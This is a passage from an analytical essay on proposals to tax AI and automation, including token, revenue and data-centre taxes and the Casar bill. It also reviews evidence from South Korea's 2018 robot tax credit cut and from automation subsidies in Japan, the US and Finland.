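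Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for an AI sovereign wealth fund uses two of these limits. According to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*, the bill applies to companies with more than $200 million in receipts from AI businesses, and it defines AI services partly by how much computing power went into training the model. The tax is a one-time transfer of half the company's stock, so it doesn't raise the cost of using AI for any particular task. Companies with other businesses would have to separate their AI business from the rest, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*. This is difficult when the same computers do both kinds of work. Faivre and Cen ask whether the electricity behind a search engine is AI-related if the search results later help to train a model.

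They suggest two ways around the problem. A government could tax something it can already measure, such as profits, sales or electricity, and accept that the tax will hit some activity that has little to do with AI. Or it could rely on companies' own claims and tax all the data centre activity of any firm that advertises an AI product. That would discourage exaggerated marketing, but a company could escape the tax by no longer advertising its product as AI.

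Some opponents think tax law should not distinguish AI from other technology at all. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts model laws for US states, has written *The Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act* on the principle that tax should be neutral between technologies. The act would ban both taxes on computing power and special tax treatment of AI subscriptions. ALEC does identify a real inconsistency. If one bookkeeping program uses AI and another does the same job with ordinary code, an AI tax would fall only on the first, though both save the same bookkeeper's hours.

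### Seven tax bases compared

A tax base is what the government measures to calculate a tax. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) classes only four of its 34 options as automation taxes, which employers pay. Many of the others fall on AI companies or on the data centres that house their computers. The table covers the main candidates from both groups.

| Base | Who sends the payment | Existing records | Easiest way to avoid it | Separates replacing workers from helping them? |
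|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | Firm that owns the robot | Invoices, asset registers | Buy machines outside the definition | No |
| Lost tax deductions | Firm that buys the machine | Tax returns | Rent the machine | No |
| Payroll-equivalent charge | Firm that uses the machine | None for machine work | Understate how much work the machine does | No |
| Layoffs | Employer | Layoff notices, payroll records | Leave vacancies unfilled | Partly |
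| Computing power | Data centre operator or its customers | Cloud bills, electricity meters | Build a private data centre or compute abroad | No |
| Tokens | AI company | Usage logs, bills | Run a model in-house | No |
| AI revenue | AI company | Sales accounts | Sell AI bundled with other products | No |

Withdrawing a deduction is simple for machines that firms buy, because firms already list them on their tax returns. But a firm that rents a robot or subscribes to an AI service has nothing to depreciate and deducts the fee as an ordinary running cost. To close that gap, the law would have to deny the deduction for some subscriptions, and an inspector would have to decide which ones automate work. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* rates this kind of rule as hard to audit.

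Faivre and Cen think a payroll-equivalent charge fits the purpose best in principle, because payroll taxes fund pensions and health care, and their revenue falls when machines replace employees. But it is hard to work out what a machine "earns". OnLabor describes the price of a token as, in effect, the wage for machine labour, which would give the tax office a figure to use. But firms use AI because that wage is far below a person's, so a payroll tax on it would raise far less than the payroll tax it replaces. The alternative is to tax what a person would have earned for the same work. That gets harder to estimate every year, because people eventually stop doing the work and there is no recent wage to compare.

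A levy on layoffs could draw on better records. US employers with at least 100 employees must already give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. A bill described in Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* would also make them state whether AI was a "substantial factor" and estimate the share of job losses it caused. But a levy would give every employer a reason to estimate low. It would also miss firms that shrink by not replacing people who leave, and new firms that use AI from the start and never hire anyone to lay off. By making layoffs more expensive, it would also make hiring riskier.

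Computing power is the broadest of the AI tax bases because it covers both training and using models. Faivre and Cen point out that a tax on purchases of computing would encourage large firms to build their own data centres. A government could also tax the computing that firms do in-house, but only at a fixed amount per unit, because without a sale there is no price to take a percentage of. Electricity is easy to measure, but one meter may record the power used for AI, video streaming and payroll software.

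A fixed tax per token would raise the cost of cheap models by a larger percentage than that of expensive ones. According to Digital Today, the investor Mark Cuban has proposed charging commercial AI providers less than 50 cents per million tokens. A 50-cent tax would add 10 percent to the cost of a model that sells for $5 per million tokens and double the cost of one that sells for 50 cents. The number of tokens in a sentence also varies with the model and the language, so users of some languages would pay more to say the same thing.

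A tax set as a percentage of the price adds the same share to the cost of cheap and expensive models. It would still tax some languages more than others, because a sentence that needs more tokens costs more to begin with. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* therefore proposes separate rates for different languages. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, suggests a 10 percent surcharge in *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*. He says this would roughly match what employers pay in payroll taxes, but only the rates are similar. The AI Daily Brief reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has floated a 3 percent levy on revenue from the use of models. Both taxes would raise money even from AI companies that make no profit. Ramzanali notes that several of the leading ones make none and so pay no federal corporate income tax. A revenue tax is harder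 to apply when an office software company adds AI to a package it sells at a single price, because somebody has to decide how much of that price is for the AI.

Almost none of these tax bases distinguishes a tool that replaces a worker from one that makes a worker more productive. The same subscription can do either, depending on what the buyer does next. Choi and Connell (2026), in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, note that even the heads of the leading AI companies disagree about which effect will dominate. They conclude from their model that any fixed tax policy is too fragile, because it commits the government to one answer in advance.

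### A retailer that adopts AI customer service

Suppose a retailer employs 100 customer service agents. Each earns $40,000 a year and costs the firm $45,000 with taxes and benefits. The retailer buys an AI service that handles 400,000 conversations a year, as many as 40 agents would. It pays the vendor $1 per conversation, or $400,000 a year. The vendor spends 25 cents of that dollar, or $100,000 a year, on tokens from an AI developer. If the retailer lays off 40 agents, it saves $1.8 million a year on staff and comes out $1.4 million ahead.

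It could instead keep all 100 agents and have them spend the freed time on difficult cases, or lay off the 40 and run a freely downloadable model on its own computers. The table compares four taxes in these three situations. The $5,000 layoff levy is only an illustration.

| Tax | Buys the service, lays off 40 | Buys the service, lays off nobody | Runs its own model, lays off 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
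| Payroll-equivalent: 15.3% of what people would have earned | $244,800 a year | $244,800 a year | $244,800 a year |
| Layoff levy: $5,000 per person | $200,000 once | $0 | $200,000 once |
| Token tax: 2% of the value of tokens sold | $2,000 a year | $2,000 a year | $0 |
| AI revenue tax: 3% of the service fee | $12,000 a year | $12,000 a year | $0 |

Only the layoff levy is different for the retailer that keeps its staff. It would be zero in the first case too if the retailer waited for 40 agents to leave, which might not take long in a call centre. The payroll-equivalent charge is the largest and applies in all three cases, but someone has to establish that the machine does the work of 40 people and that they would have earned $40,000 each. The retailer might well argue that half the conversations are simple questions that customers would otherwise have looked up themselves. If the tax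 office instead treated the $400,000 fee as the machine's wage, the charge would fall to $61,200.

The token and revenue taxes need no such judgement, since the AI companies already have the billing records. But both taxes are tiny compared with the $1.4 million saving, and neither applies once the retailer runs its own model.

### The AI Tax and Work Protection Act

The rates for the last two taxes in the table come from H.R. 10044, the most detailed token tax proposal in the US Congress. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, introduced it with Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs on 6 August 2026, and the House referred it to its education and tax committees, according to the official record in U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026).

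The bill would put a yearly tax on companies that develop, modify or sell access to certain foundation models, which are large general-purpose AI models. PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary of the bill, sets out the calculation. A company works out two amounts and pays the larger:

token amount = token rate × market value of the tokens it processes

transaction amount = transaction rate × (payments for AI services + certain dealings with related companies)

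The token rate would be 2 percent and the transaction rate 3 percent while unemployment is at or below 5 percent, and both would rise if unemployment went higher. Unemployment would be measured by U-4, which includes people who have stopped looking for work because they think there is none for them. The tax would start one year after the bill becomes law, and some research and nonprofit uses would be exempt.

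A company that sells all its tokens at market price would pay the 3 percent of its AI revenue. The token amount is larger only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times that revenue, which could happen if the company gives many of them away or uses them itself. For example, a developer with $1 billion in AI sales that also processes another $1 billion of tokens for free users would owe $40 million on its $2 billion of tokens, against $30 million on its sales. Using both formulas therefore makes it harder to avoid the tax by setting an artificially low price.

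In the retailer's case, the AI developer would owe $3,000 on its $100,000 of sales. The customer service company might owe another $12,000 if it modifies the model or counts as selling access to it. The tokens would then be taxed twice, which would give the two companies a reason to merge.

The bill has a special rule for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a company that deploys such a model pays the tax if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. A retailer that laid off 40 agents and ran its own model would owe about $2,000 on the market value of its tokens. This rule is the only part of the tax that depends on whether AI replaces workers. It may be hard to apply to a growing retailer that lays nobody off but hires fewer people than it would have without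 AI.

All the revenue would go to a new Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to states, cities, schools and nonprofits to create jobs in areas such as child care and construction. Because the tax rates rise with unemployment, the programme could grow as more people need work. But the rates rise whatever caused the unemployment, so AI companies would also pay more in an ordinary recession. The Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency.

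Casar's earlier plan was somewhat different. Casar (2026), in *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, wanted the tax to measure computing power as well as tokens, so that companies couldn't manipulate their token counts, and to charge big corporations more than individual users. He also accepted that the tax might slow adoption, and called this "a feature as much as a bug". (At 2 or 3 percent, the effect on adoption may be small.)

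### Taxes on data centres

Other Democrats would tax the data centres where AI runs. In August, Senator Ron Wyden proposed taxing data centre operators' gross receipts and ending their immediate write-offs, Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. He released draft legal text on 23 October. The draft would also remove research tax credits and the tax relief that data centres get for locating in designated poorer areas, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security, Fair Contributions* (2026). The revenue would help support displaced workers.

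In an opinion article in *Time*, Senator Elizabeth Warren called for an excise tax based on the energy data centres use. In September, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) still described her proposal as a call for a tax. One possible version of such a tax, in a House bill from Andrea Salinas, would charge 1 cent per kilowatt-hour at data centres with more than 1 megawatt of capacity. Salinas expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies 176 billion kilowatt-hours of taxed electricity.

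None of these taxes had become law by late October 2026. Casar's bill had gained one more sponsor, Ro Khanna, but had not been voted on, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. Wyden's tax was a discussion draft, and Warren's was a published proposal. Faivre and Cen note that the Senate can pass tax bills with a simple majority through a process called budget reconciliation. Some states have moved faster. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centre electricity use.

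A data centre tax is a blunt way to discourage automation because it raises the cost of everything the computers do. The retailer would notice only a slightly higher price for its AI service. The tax is better suited to paying for the strain that data centres put on local power and water supplies, since that strain depends on how much they use and not on whose work they replace.

### Whether a token tax is enforceable

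The best-developed argument for token taxes is in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, a position paper from March 2026. The main advantages it claims are that governments could enforce the tax through the cloud companies that rent computers to AI developers, and that the revenue would go to the country where people use the AI, even if the computers are elsewhere. Argentina or Greece could then tax local use of AI from a country that collects most of the industry's other taxes.

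To enforce the tax, the cloud company would first check an AI company's reported token count against its own logs, without looking inside the model. If it couldn't verify the count, the government would charge a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. If that didn't work either, the AI company would have to show auditors how its model produces text.

The paper acknowledges that the first two stages don't work yet, so for now auditors would need access to the models, which raises intellectual property problems. Token counts are hard to check from outside because the same text can split into tokens in several valid ways, a company can secretly substitute a cheaper model for the one its customer is paying for, and some models generate long reasoning that the customer never sees.

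Much of this checking may be unnecessary, though, because the paper's tax is a percentage of the customer's bill. A tax office mainly needs to know what the customer paid, and it can compare the AI company's sales with its business customers' accounts. It would need token counts if the tax were a fixed charge per token, or if there were no bill.

But a percentage tax also weakens one of the paper's arguments against taxing computing power. If a developer halves the calculations needed to write 1,000 tokens, a tax on calculations falls by half even though the AI replaces as much work as before. The paper argues that a token tax would stay the same. That is true of a fixed charge per token, but a percentage tax would also fall if the developer passed its savings on to customers.

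The paper also follows Korinek and Lockwood in exempting sales from one business to another, so the retailer would pay no tax on the AI that replaced its agents. A value-added tax has a similar effect, since businesses can usually reclaim it. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*, Bray, a critic of AI taxes, suggests extending value-added tax to the digital services it doesn't yet cover. That would raise revenue from consumers in much the same way, without requiring a definition of AI or a token.

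Faivre and Cen consider a tax that does reach businesses. They see some value in making firms think harder before replacing people with AI, but object that the tax also raises the cost of AI that helps workers. It would not cover most of the computing used to develop models, and it could lead firms to use in-house AI instead. The tax scholars Vikram Chand, Svetislav Kostić and Ariene Reis were already sceptical of robot and AI taxes in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence and Robots* (2020), and recommended taxes to fund education instead.

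The March position paper treats models that firms run themselves as an unsolved problem. It suggests an international register of advanced AI chips, along with hardware that can report how its owner uses it. A government might be able to find a large private data centre with the register. But the retailer's 400,000 conversations a year come to less than one a minute, which a single server could probably handle. To find that server, a government would have to monitor computers in ordinary offices.

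Faivre and Cen argue that if the tax is low, companies for which AI is only a tool are unlikely to avoid it by developing their own models from scratch, because doing so is expensive. Open-weight models weaken this argument, since the retailer can run one without having to develop it. Even so, it wouldn't hire an engineer to avoid a $2,000 tax. It might if the token tax were meant to replace the $244,800 in payroll taxes on its former agents, which would require a rate of about 245 percent.

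## What happened when governments changed the tax treatment of automation

None of the proposed token taxes has taken effect, and economists have no true robot tax to study. The closest evidence comes from tax breaks and subsidies for factory equipment. South Korea reduced its tax break in 2018, which raised the price of robots much as a small tax would. Japan, the United States and Finland instead made machines cheaper.

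### South Korea's smaller tax credit

South Korea uses more robots per worker than any other country, with about 1,000 for every 10,000 manufacturing employees in 2021, according to Braun (2026), in *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation*. From 2002, a Korean firm that bought automation equipment could subtract part of the price from its corporate tax bill, in addition to claiming the usual depreciation. This credit was due to expire at the end of 2017. That August, the new government of Moon Jae-in proposed extending it for two years at lower rates. Yoon (2017), in *Korea takes first step to introduce 'robot tax'*, quoted an industry source who thought the proposal was similar enough to a robot tax to justify the comparison.

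Braun describes the cut as one of several measures to reduce tax breaks for big companies, and small firms kept the full credit, so slowing automation doesn't seem to have been the aim.

| Firm size | Credit in 2017 | Credit from 2018 | Yearly cost of a robot in 2017 (no corporate tax = 100) | Yearly cost from 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 7% | 7% | 93.7 | 93.7 |
| Medium | 5% | 3% | 96.3 | 98.9 |
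| Large | 3% | 1% | 98.9 | 101.6 |

The last two columns apply the user-cost formula with Braun's corporate tax rate of 24 percent, a 5 percent discount rate and the usual five-year write-off for Korean robots. Losing two points of credit raises the yearly cost by about 2.7 percent, because a firm pays only about three-quarters of the price after the credit and the deductions. The lost credit came to $440 on an average Korean robot, which cost about $22,000.

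The table also shows that this quasi-robot tax was mild. A medium-sized firm still paid slightly less for a robot than it would have with no corporate tax. For these firms the government was reducing a subsidy, so even an opponent of robot taxes could support the change on Diamond and Mirrlees's reasoning.

Besides robots, firms could claim the credit for computer-controlled machine tools, automatic warehouses, production software, chipmaking equipment and high-speed spinning machines.

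### Fewer robots, but no clear change in jobs

Braun's account is a chapter written with Svea Holtmann, Jae Cho, Reinald Koch and Dominika Langenmayr. It mainly compares robot installations in Korean and Japanese industries before and after 2018, and two groups of Korean firms, using the financial accounts of about 2,500 firms from 2014 to 2021. Half of these firms lost part of the credit. The other half were of similar size and age and in the same industries, but kept the full credit because they qualified as small firms. Firms of similar size can differ in status because a Korean firm can lose its small-firm status by belonging to a large business group, however few people it employs.

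The firms' accounts don't record robots, so the second comparison uses all investment in fixed assets. It also splits the firms by size and age, as a rough measure of how easily they can raise money. The ranges in the table are 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Estimated change | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Robot installations, relative to Japan | −30% | −50% to −3% |
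| Investment, all affected firms | −2.8% of assets | −4.6% to −1.0% |
| Investment, firms with easy access to finance | +0.3% of assets | −1.3% to +1.9% |
| Investment, other affected firms | −5.5% of assets | −8.6% to −2.4% |
| Employees, all affected firms | +2% | −1% to +5% |
| Employees, firms with easy access to finance | +4% | 0% to +9% |
| Employees, other affected firms | +2% | −4% to +7% |

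Within Korea, robot installations also fell more in industries where more firms lost part of the credit. But the comparison with Japan is less certain than the 30 percent figure suggests. Measured in numbers of robots rather than percentages, the gap is 547 robots per industry per year, and Braun and her co-authors can't rule out that it is zero.

On average, affected firms did not hire significantly more people. The 4 percent rise at firms with easy access to finance is the best evidence that a robot tax saves jobs. Braun concludes that these firms replaced robots with workers. Firms with less access to finance cut their investment and, on this interpretation, couldn't afford to hire instead. There are several reasons to be cautious about this evidence.

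The estimate for the second group is so imprecise that the two groups may have hired at the same rate. The firms that hired more didn't invest less, so they may not have bought fewer robots. Braun infers that they switched to other equipment. Their sales rose by about 6 percent, slightly more than their staff. If people had taken over work from robots, staff should have risen more than sales. Firms growing for an unrelated reason would show much the same pattern.

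Operating profit at the same firms rose by about 19 percent, which Braun takes as a sign that the credit had encouraged wasteful investment in automation. Some waste is plausible, because a firm with a 5 percent credit will buy a robot that is worth only 95 percent of its price. But if the credit falls to 3 percent and the firm skips that robot, it avoids a loss of at most 5 percent of the price. It's hard to see how savings that small could raise profits by about 19 percent.

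Braun and her co-authors also excluded the biggest companies from the firm-level results, dropping those with operating profits above 300 billion won (roughly $230 million) because their corporate tax rate changed in the same year. That probably removes the largest carmakers and chipmakers, which buy many of Korea's robots. The employment figures therefore don't cover these companies, although the 30 percent fall does.

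Accounts of the study differ on the main points. The abstract of the earlier version, *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax* (Holtmann, Braun and colleagues, 2025), says that affected firms "increased employment", and the preface to Braun's thesis repeats this. The 2026 tables support that claim only for firms with easy access to finance. A summary by ITIF, the think tank behind *Don't tax the robot*, correctly calls the average effect on jobs insignificant, but wrongly says the credit for large firms fell from 7 to 3 percent. The summary and Braun's introduction both put the fall in robots at 28 percent, but the published coefficient implies 30 percent.

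### More workers, less pay per worker

Dongik Kang, Jung Hyuk Lee and Simon Quach studied the same reform in *The Welfare Effects of a Robot Tax* (2024). They used tax returns, which show who claimed the credit, and relied mainly on the revenue thresholds that separate firm size categories. According to Braun, they also found fewer robots and some shift toward workers. At firms with revenue between 50 and 200 billion won (roughly $40 million to $150 million), employment rose by about 3.8 percent and earnings per worker fell.

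The two studies agree fairly well here, which makes the result more credible. In Braun's study, firms with easy access to finance employed 4.3 percent more people but spent only 1.3 percent more on staff. If nobody else's pay changed, the new employees earned about 30 percent of the average, which is very low for a full-time job. Perhaps many of them worked part-time, or pay rose more slowly for everyone, or the estimate of staff costs is too low (it is not precise enough to exclude a rise of 4 or 5 percent).

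Workers' welfare depends on pay as much as headcount. A firm that employs 3.8 percent more people at lower average pay has not increased its workers' total income by 3.8 percent. How much the new employees gain depends on what they would otherwise have earned, as with the warehouse packer. An assessment of the policy should also count firms' gains and losses and the revenue the government saved by paying out less in credits.

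The tax returns also show that only about 5 percent of small firms and almost 25 percent of large ones used the credit. For those that did, it covered 5 to 15 percent of the tax bill. Any average effect across all affected firms must therefore come mostly from this minority, unless firms that never claimed the credit also changed their behaviour.

### Can two points of tax credit explain a 30 percent fall?

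A two-point rise in the price of a robot and a 30 percent fall in installations imply an elasticity of about 15, or about 11 if the 2.7 percent rise in yearly cost is used instead. By comparison, Chodorow-Reich put the long-run response of a single firm's capital at around 3. Taken at face value, the Korean result implies that the 5.1 percent tax in Guerreiro and colleagues' model would cut robot installations almost in half.

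Part of the gap arises because Chodorow-Reich's elasticity applies to the number of machines a firm has, while the Korean one applies to the number it buys each year. While a firm is reducing its stock of machines, its purchases fall much more sharply than the stock does.

Suppose a factory has 100 robots and replaces the 15 that wear out each year. With an elasticity of 3, a 2.7 percent rise in the yearly cost of a robot lowers the number the owner wants to 92. If the factory reduces its stock to that number over four years, it buys about 50 robots in that time instead of 60, or 16 percent fewer. After that, its purchases recover to 8 percent below the old level. Ordinary estimates can therefore account for about half of the Korean fall over the four years studied, and 16 percent is well within the study's range of 3 to 50 percent.

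Other research on tax breaks has found similarly large responses. Braun cites Eichfelder and colleagues, who found that investment fell by 17 to 20 percent when a government ended a 40 percent first-year write-off. By Braun's figures, such a write-off is worth about 1.8 percent of a machine's price, close to the two points that Korea took away. But according to a figure from a Korean policy conference, reported in Kwon's *Korean Corporate Tax Share 1.3 Times OECD Average*, cutting the corporate tax by three points raises total investment by only 3.5 percent.

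The fall in firms' total investment is harder to believe. Firms in the sample normally invested about 6 percent of their assets a year, in line with the 5 percent average for audited Korean companies in Asia Economy's *Hankyungyeon "If Tax Credit Rate Increases by 1%P, Corporate Investment Will Increase"*. Even if all of that investment had qualified for the credit, losing two percentage points would have cost a firm 0.12 percent of its assets. Investment fell by 2.8 percent of assets, more than twenty times as much. Among firms with less access to finance, it fell by about 45 times as much as the lost credit. Braun suggests that these firms cut back because the smaller credit left them short of cash, but the lost credit explains very little of a fall that large. The result is also somewhat fragile, because among the four-fifths of observations that include employment data, the average fall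 is 1.7 percent of assets and no longer statistically significant.

The employment gain is also too large by the textbook formula from the first section. Even if automation equipment made up 30 percent of a firm's costs, a 2.7 percent rise in its price would increase employment by 4 percent only if the elasticity of substitution exceeded the elasticity of demand by about 5. Nakatani and Miyamoto's main scenario uses an elasticity of substitution of 1.9.

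### What else changed in Korea around 2018

The credit cut alone may not explain results of this size. The same government also reduced research credits for large firms and cut the credit for safety equipment by two points. Braun suggests that managers of large companies may also have expected further measures against them, and cites evidence that firms respond strongly to tax changes that are part of a wider policy shift. A robot tax might therefore have a smaller effect under a business-friendly government.

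*The economic effects of a rapid increase in the minimum wage* (Doh, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that the minimum wage also rose during this period, from 53 percent of the median wage in 2017 to 63 percent in 2019, and that the speed of the increase was largely unexpected. Higher wages should make robots more attractive, so the increase can't easily explain why installations fell. But it could distort the comparison between firms. If small firms employ more people near the minimum wage, they had more reason to reduce staff and buy machines. Larger firms would then appear to hire more and invest less than small firms, even if the tax credit had no effect on them. Braun and her co-authors limit this problem by comparing firms with similar staff costs, but they can't match firms on how many employees earned close to the minimum.

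Robot purchases also come in waves. Korean robots are concentrated in electronics and cars, where a company buys hundreds at once when it builds a plant and then few for several years. The comparison with Japan accounts for a worldwide slump in an industry such as electronics, but not for one that mainly affects Korean producers. The comparison between Korean industries has the same weakness, because the industries with the most large firms may also have the biggest swings in plant building.

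Another difficulty is that installations in Korea began to fall in 2017, when firms still received the full credit and had good reason to buy before it shrank. If some firms did buy early, part of the 2018 drop reflects purchases moved forward to 2017. But the gap with Japan persisted after 2018, so early buying can't be the full explanation.

Larger Japanese firms also lost a tax break for robots, in March 2017, nine months before the Korean cut (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito 2024, *Robots on Sale*). It was then worth up to 4 percent of the price as a credit, twice what Korean firms lost. If firms respond to tax as strongly as the Korean estimate implies, installations at large Japanese firms should have fallen sharply too. Comparing Korea with Japan would then understate the true effect in Korea, and the elasticity would be even higher than 11. It seems more likely that robot purchases respond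 less to tax than the estimate implies, and that some of the Korean decline had other causes.

The Korean reform probably reduced robot purchases, since both studies found a drop using different data. A fall of 10 or 15 percent fits other research better than a fall of 30 percent. The evidence on jobs is consistent with anything from a very small loss to a moderate gain.

South Korea has since made its tax credits for investment more generous again. PwC's *Korea, Republic of* lists a current credit that starts at 1 percent for large firms, 5 percent for medium-sized ones and 10 percent for small ones, with an extra 3 percent on investment above a firm's recent average. The government's 2025 tax reform would give AI data centres credits of 15 to 25 percent, according to Asia Economy's *[2025 Tax Reform] Expanded AI Tax Benefits*. The argument about jobs has also returned. ITIF's *Hyundai Motor's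 Humanoid Robot Debate and Korea's Real AI Challenge* (2026) describes union resistance to the carmaker's plan to use humanoid robots.

### When governments made machines cheaper

In Japan, small and medium-sized firms could get tax breaks for equipment throughout the 2010s. Larger firms had none until January 2014, when the government let them either deduct the full price of advanced equipment at once or take a 5 percent credit. The government made the terms less generous in April 2016 and ended the scheme a year later. Adachi and colleagues could therefore compare larger firms, whose tax treatment changed three times, with smaller firms, which were eligible for tax breaks throughout.

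Unlike the Korean researchers, they also had data on robots at individual firms. They sent a questionnaire to 13,000 manufacturers, asking accounting departments to check their fixed-asset registers for every robot bought since 2010. About 1,700 replied.

Firms bought significantly more robots when they qualified for the tax break. Employment was higher one to three years after a firm first adopted robots, and the number of production workers didn't fall. In interviews, managers said they planned how to move workers from tasks the robots would take over to other work.

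The headline result on employment, though, comes from following firms before and after they bought robots, not from the tax change. A firm that expects more orders is likely to buy robots and hire people at the same time. When Adachi and colleagues look only at robots that firms bought because of the tax break, they describe the evidence for higher sales and employment as "partial". The tax break also covered other machinery and software, so if a firm used it to buy a robot and a new production line, then hired people to run the line, even this estimate would include those jobs in the robot's effect. The survey also missed firms that had closed before 2022 and over-represented firms with good credit scores.

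The US evidence points the same way and doesn't depend on who answered a survey. As the first section described, studies by Curtis and colleagues and by Garrett and colleagues found higher employment after faster write-offs, though the write-offs covered nearly all equipment, not just robots.

In Finland, Johannes Hirvonen, Aapo Stenhammar and Joonas Tuhkuri (2022) studied manufacturers that received government subsidies for new technology. These manufacturers hired more people. According to Braun, the firms used the technology to make new kinds of products rather than to make the same products with fewer workers. If a new machine lets a metalworking shop accept more complicated orders, it creates work for its operators, and a tax that stopped the shop from buying it would protect no jobs.

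The Korean and Finnish results may both be right. Korea already had so many robots that an additional one was more likely to take over a routine task on a product the firm had made for years. A Finnish firm that applied for a subsidy probably wanted to make a new product, and officials may have preferred such applications. An automation tax would therefore save more jobs in some industries than in others, and could reduce employment in industries where machines mainly make new products possible.

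### Why a gain at one firm can be a loss at another

*The Effects of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics on Employment and Wages*, a study of Korean manufacturers, lists the usual reasons why firms that automate don't shrink. Their costs fall, so they can sell more. They create tasks that people do better than machines. And some machines need people to work with them.

The first of these reasons applies to a single firm but not to a whole industry. A firm that cuts its price takes customers from its competitors, which then need fewer workers. If all the firms cut their prices together, none gains customers from the others, and total sales grow only as much as the lower prices lead customers to buy more of the product.

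A hypothetical industry has ten equal firms with 100 workers each. Machines make up 30 percent of costs and the elasticity of substitution is 0.7, as in the first section's example. Customers switch easily between the ten firms (an elasticity of 5) but don't buy much more when the whole industry's prices fall (an elasticity of 0.5). A subsidy lowers the cost of machines by 10 percent.

| Who gets the subsidy | Workers at a subsidised firm | Workers at each other firm | Workers in the industry |
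|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 100 | 1,000 |
| One firm | 111.6 | 98.7 | 999.4 |
| All ten firms | 99.4 | – | 994 |

When one firm gets the subsidy, it hires almost 12 people, and its nine competitors together lose slightly more than that. A researcher who compared the subsidised firm with the others would correctly find that it employed 13 percent more people, but would be wrong to conclude that the subsidy had created jobs. Difference-in-differences studies are especially prone to this mistake because a firm's closest competitors are often its best comparison group.

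Daron Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Pascual Restrepo (2020) found that French manufacturers that adopted robots expanded, but their competitors shrank by enough that employment in the industry as a whole fell. Adachi and colleagues contrast this research with their own because the French adopters also came to rely less on production workers.

Studies of whole regions avoid some of the problem, because they count the jobs lost at nearby competitors. In the best-known example, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that robots reduced employment and wages in US local labour markets. Garrett and colleagues instead found job gains at the county level, perhaps because most equipment isn't designed to replace people. Regions also compete with one another, so a county that gains jobs may be taking them from another.

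*Automation and Taxation* finds that robots replace workers in the industries that use them most, but the number of jobs in the country as a whole doesn't change noticeably. Wages are lower where robots spread faster. Braun cites other research, including a study of Germany by Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues, in which robots didn't reduce overall employment either. People who lose factory jobs eventually find work elsewhere, or young people never take factory jobs in the first place. The harm is then lower pay or worse prospects, which job counts don't measure.

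This affects how to read the Korean results, because that reform also treated competitors differently. If larger firms lost customers to small firms that kept the 7 percent credit, some of the jobs lost at the larger firms would have moved to the small ones. If the larger firms instead replaced robots with people, they may have hired some of them away from small firms. In either case, the difference between the two groups overstates the change in total employment.

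A tax on every firm in an industry would have the opposite effect to the one in the last row of the table, at least for firms that compete only with one another. A 10 percent tax on machines would add about 6 jobs for every 1,000. If machines replaced people more easily, with an elasticity of substitution of 1.9, it would add about 42. Neither the Korean studies nor the subsidy studies measure this industry-wide effect, since each compares firms or places that a policy affected with others it affected less.

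## Whether a tax of plausible size would slow AI adoption

Greg Casar, who introduced the token tax bill in Congress, argued in The American Prospect for an AI tax that would "slow down job loss" as well as pay for new jobs. South Korea's reform suggests that firms buy somewhat fewer robots when a government makes them more expensive. It's less clear that a tax would reduce firms' use of AI, because they pay for AI differently and its price falls much faster.

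A firm that owns robots can put off new purchases while it keeps using the ones it has, which is partly why Korean robot purchases fell so sharply. Most firms rent AI and pay for what they use, so they can't delay spending in this way. The same rise in cost should therefore reduce their spending on AI by a smaller percentage than it reduced robot purchases. Faivre and Cen also point out that AI is intangible and often embedded in other services. A firm may not notice the tax in the price of its office software.

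AI also affects different workers than robots do. *The Labor Market Impact of Digital Technologies* (Aum and Shin, 2025) compared Korean regions with more and less exposure to AI and other digital technology. Job losses fell mainly on highly skilled workers and women, particularly in services outside the IT industry, whereas robots had mostly displaced less skilled men in factories. *Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Robots for Employment and Labor Productivity* (Park and Shin, 2025) matched Korean firms that adopted robots or AI with similar firms that didn't. Firms that adopted either technology hired more people, at first on temporary contracts, but only AI raised output per worker. As with robots, the firms that adopted AI may simply have taken business from their competitors.

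### How long a tax delays adoption

Suppose AI can do a task for *c* dollars, a worker costs *w*, and *c* falls at a continuous rate *g* per year. (If the price halves every year, *g* is ln 2, or about 0.69.) Without a tax, the firm adopts AI once *c* falls to *w*. With a tax at rate *t*, it waits until *c*(1 + *t*) falls to *w*, so the price before tax has to shrink by a further factor of 1 + *t*. The extra wait is:

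delay = ln(1 + *t*) / *g* years

A tax delays AI adoption by the same amount of time in low-wage and high-wage tasks, because the wage cancels out of the formula. The formula assumes that the AI company passes the whole tax on to its customers.

| Tax rate | Price falls 5% a year | Price halves every year | Price falls fivefold a year | Price falls tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.6 months | 10 days | 4 days | 3 days |
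| 10% | 22 months | 50 days | 22 days | 15 days |
| 50% | 7.9 years | 7 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| 400% | 31 years | 2.3 years | 1 year | 8 months |

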